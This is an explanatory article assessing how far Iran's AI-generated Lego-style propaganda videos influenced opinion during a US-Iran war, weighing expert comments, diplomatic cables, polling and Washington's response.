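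A study of Russian propaganda suggests that AI can increase a propagandist's output without noticeably changing how persuasive each piece is. In a 2025 article, Morgan Wack, Darren Linvill and two colleagues examined DCWeekly, a website with Russian ties that posed as an American news outlet. After the site began using a language model in September 2023, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. Readers in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. If Explosive Media benefited in the same way, AI gave it more chances to produce a hit, but each video's persuasiveness still depended on the joke.

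### Expert praise and embassy cables

Several specialists thought the videos were working. In RFE/RL's *Lego, Hip-Hop, And Deepfakes*, Max Lesser called them "probably one of the most successful propaganda efforts" he had seen Iran aim at foreigners. Lesser is an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. He rated Iran's earlier AI campaigns poorly, so the videos could have been more successful than those and still have persuaded few people.

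Brandt also wrote that Iran's approach was working, but she conceded that reaching people does not necessarily mean persuading them. Most of her argument is about why the format is hard to answer. Emma Briant called the videos "highly sophisticated" in a BBC report quoted by UNB, which is a judgement about how well they were made. The Day's *Iran’s ‘Lego slopaganda’ reaches millions* states that the videos are shifting global opinion in Iran's favour, but its only evidence is their popularity.

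At least one person seems to have believed a claim associated with the videos: the American TikTok user who repeated the story that the pilot's rescue was cover for stealing uranium. Her case is better evidence than a view count because she stated her conclusion and urged others to trust the source. But we don't know what she thought of the war beforehand, and one influencer can't represent millions of viewers.

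In cables about Bahrain, Azerbaijan and Indonesia, American diplomats warned of growing anti-American feeling and said that pro-Iranian campaigns were amplifying it with bots and memes. Politico obtained the cables, and Aaj News summarised them in *Iran war damaging US reputation and partnerships globally*. Small Wars Journal treats them as a sign that Iran's campaign may have been effective.

The diplomats knew these countries and had no obvious wish to flatter Iran. But the hostility to the war that they described was in three Muslim-majority countries, where American bombs would have angered people even without memes. They were also asking for more freedom to respond, which gave them a reason to stress the threat. The summary does not single out the Lego-style videos.

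### Viewers who already agreed

Cory Alpert, a researcher who served in the Biden administration, argues in *AI propaganda memes are the unexpected frontline of Trump's war with Iran* (2026) that the videos give people "a new ally in their fight" rather than trying to convince them of anything new. Narges Bajoghli made a compatible point to the Wall Street Journal, in an article that To Vima republished. She said that the makers used language and arguments already circulating on the American left and right.

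This would explain why the videos could be very popular while the polls hardly moved. An American who was angry about the war could enjoy the rap and share it without changing their opinion. The video might still have made that person more willing to argue with relatives or attend a protest, but a poll question about approval would not measure that.

The African Mirror argues that the memes reach people who don't follow the news, which is a reason to expect a larger effect. Such people may have weaker opinions about foreign policy, and Velez and colleagues note that the attitudes of politically engaged people tend to be the hardest to change. It isn't known whether the videos reached many uninterested viewers, because the published counts don't show who was watching.

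The videos' novelty also makes their influence hard to judge. Small Wars Journal observes that the press often covered them as curiosities, which brought them attention. Reporters were interested partly because toy figures were rapping about a war, and that surprise wears off. RRM Canada's estimate covers only March, so it doesn't show whether audiences were still watching in the summer.

### Supporters in Tehran and Iran's image abroad

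The videos could have been useful to Iran without changing any American's mind. On 29 April, the organisers of a state-run religious rally in central Tehran showed an animation with an effigy of Trump and the coffins of American soldiers. A photograph of the scene accompanies Brandt's article. Whether or not Explosive Media made that film, officials evidently saw a use for such animation at home. Supporters who had lost their supreme leader and were living under bombardment could see their enemy humiliated, and news that foreigners were laughing too might have encouraged them further. There seems to be no survey of how they reacted.

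Iran also needed to repair its image. Lesser described a Lego-style video in which an Iranian man talks with an anti-Trump liberal in Portland, Oregon, and others that referred to Black Lives Matter protests. Some used rainbow imagery, although Iran punishes gay sex with death. The NUS Middle East Institute argues that the clips drew attention away from Iran's own record of repression by focusing on its enemy.

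Polls about Trump are a poor test of that aim, because someone can despise him and still fear Iran. A better measure is the share of Americans who consider Iran a major threat, which was 44 percent in the early March PBS News survey, down from 48 percent the previous July. That survey was taken before the series began. Asking the question again after the videos spread would give some idea of whether Iran's image had changed, though the fighting would have affected the answers too.

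### What Washington did

Iran hoped that public opinion would push the United States to stop the war. Alan Eyre, a former American diplomat who helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal, told PBS News that only "adverse domestic political pressure" would make Trump reconsider. Yet in early March, when most Americans already opposed the war, both houses of Congress rejected attempts to limit it. A month after 71 percent of Americans had asked for legislation to end the conflict, the two countries were still exchanging strikes in December.

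RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026) names the war as one of the issues that cost the president's Republican Party both chambers of Congress. But nobody has separated the influence of Explosive Media's videos on votes from that of fuel prices, so the videos can't be credited with any of that loss.

The U.S. government did react to foreign propaganda in general. In a leaked cable, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American embassies to "take an assertive stance" against anti-American messages, according to FDD's *Rubio Instructs State Department To Actively Combat Adversarial Information Warfare* (2026). Common Dreams describes the plan as a coordinated campaign by embassies around the world. The order covered all covert foreign influence, so it doesn't show that the Lego videos had alarmed Washington. Iran's embassies were improvising jokes about lost keys, while American embassies,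 according to a complaint in the Politico cables, could mostly share only messages approved by headquarters. That restriction was hard to reconcile with Rubio's order.

A year earlier Rubio had closed the State Department's office for countering foreign propaganda, Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference. It had replaced the Global Engagement Center, whose mandate Congress let lapse in December 2024. Rubio accused the office of censoring Americans, which its defenders denied. Small Wars Journal argues that the closure almost certainly made a unified response to Iran harder.

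That is likely for embassies, which lost a central source of research and advice. The office would have helped less with viewers in the United States because it focused on audiences abroad. Brandt also explains that officials developed sanctions, public exposure and cyber operations to counter hidden campaigns, while Iran's diplomats were posting jokes under their own names. Labels for AI-generated content are also poorly suited to videos that are plainly cartoons.

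Lesser said that the United States had made no meaningful response to the Lego-style videos, but he was unsure what a good one would be, because the country protects free speech and removed videos easily reappear. Small Wars Journal speculates that officials quietly encouraged YouTube to close Explosive Media's channel, but offers no evidence. The White House told the Wall Street Journal that the Iranian propaganda "clearly has no basis in reality".

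Brandt wanted the US government to keep enough staff to follow foreign campaigns as they happen, and AI companies to report more of what they see hostile users doing. Lesser wanted the government to tell Americans more about how Iran treats its own people. Either approach might help viewers understand who is addressing them. Brandt warned, however, that a heavy-handed reply could make Washington look afraid of toys.
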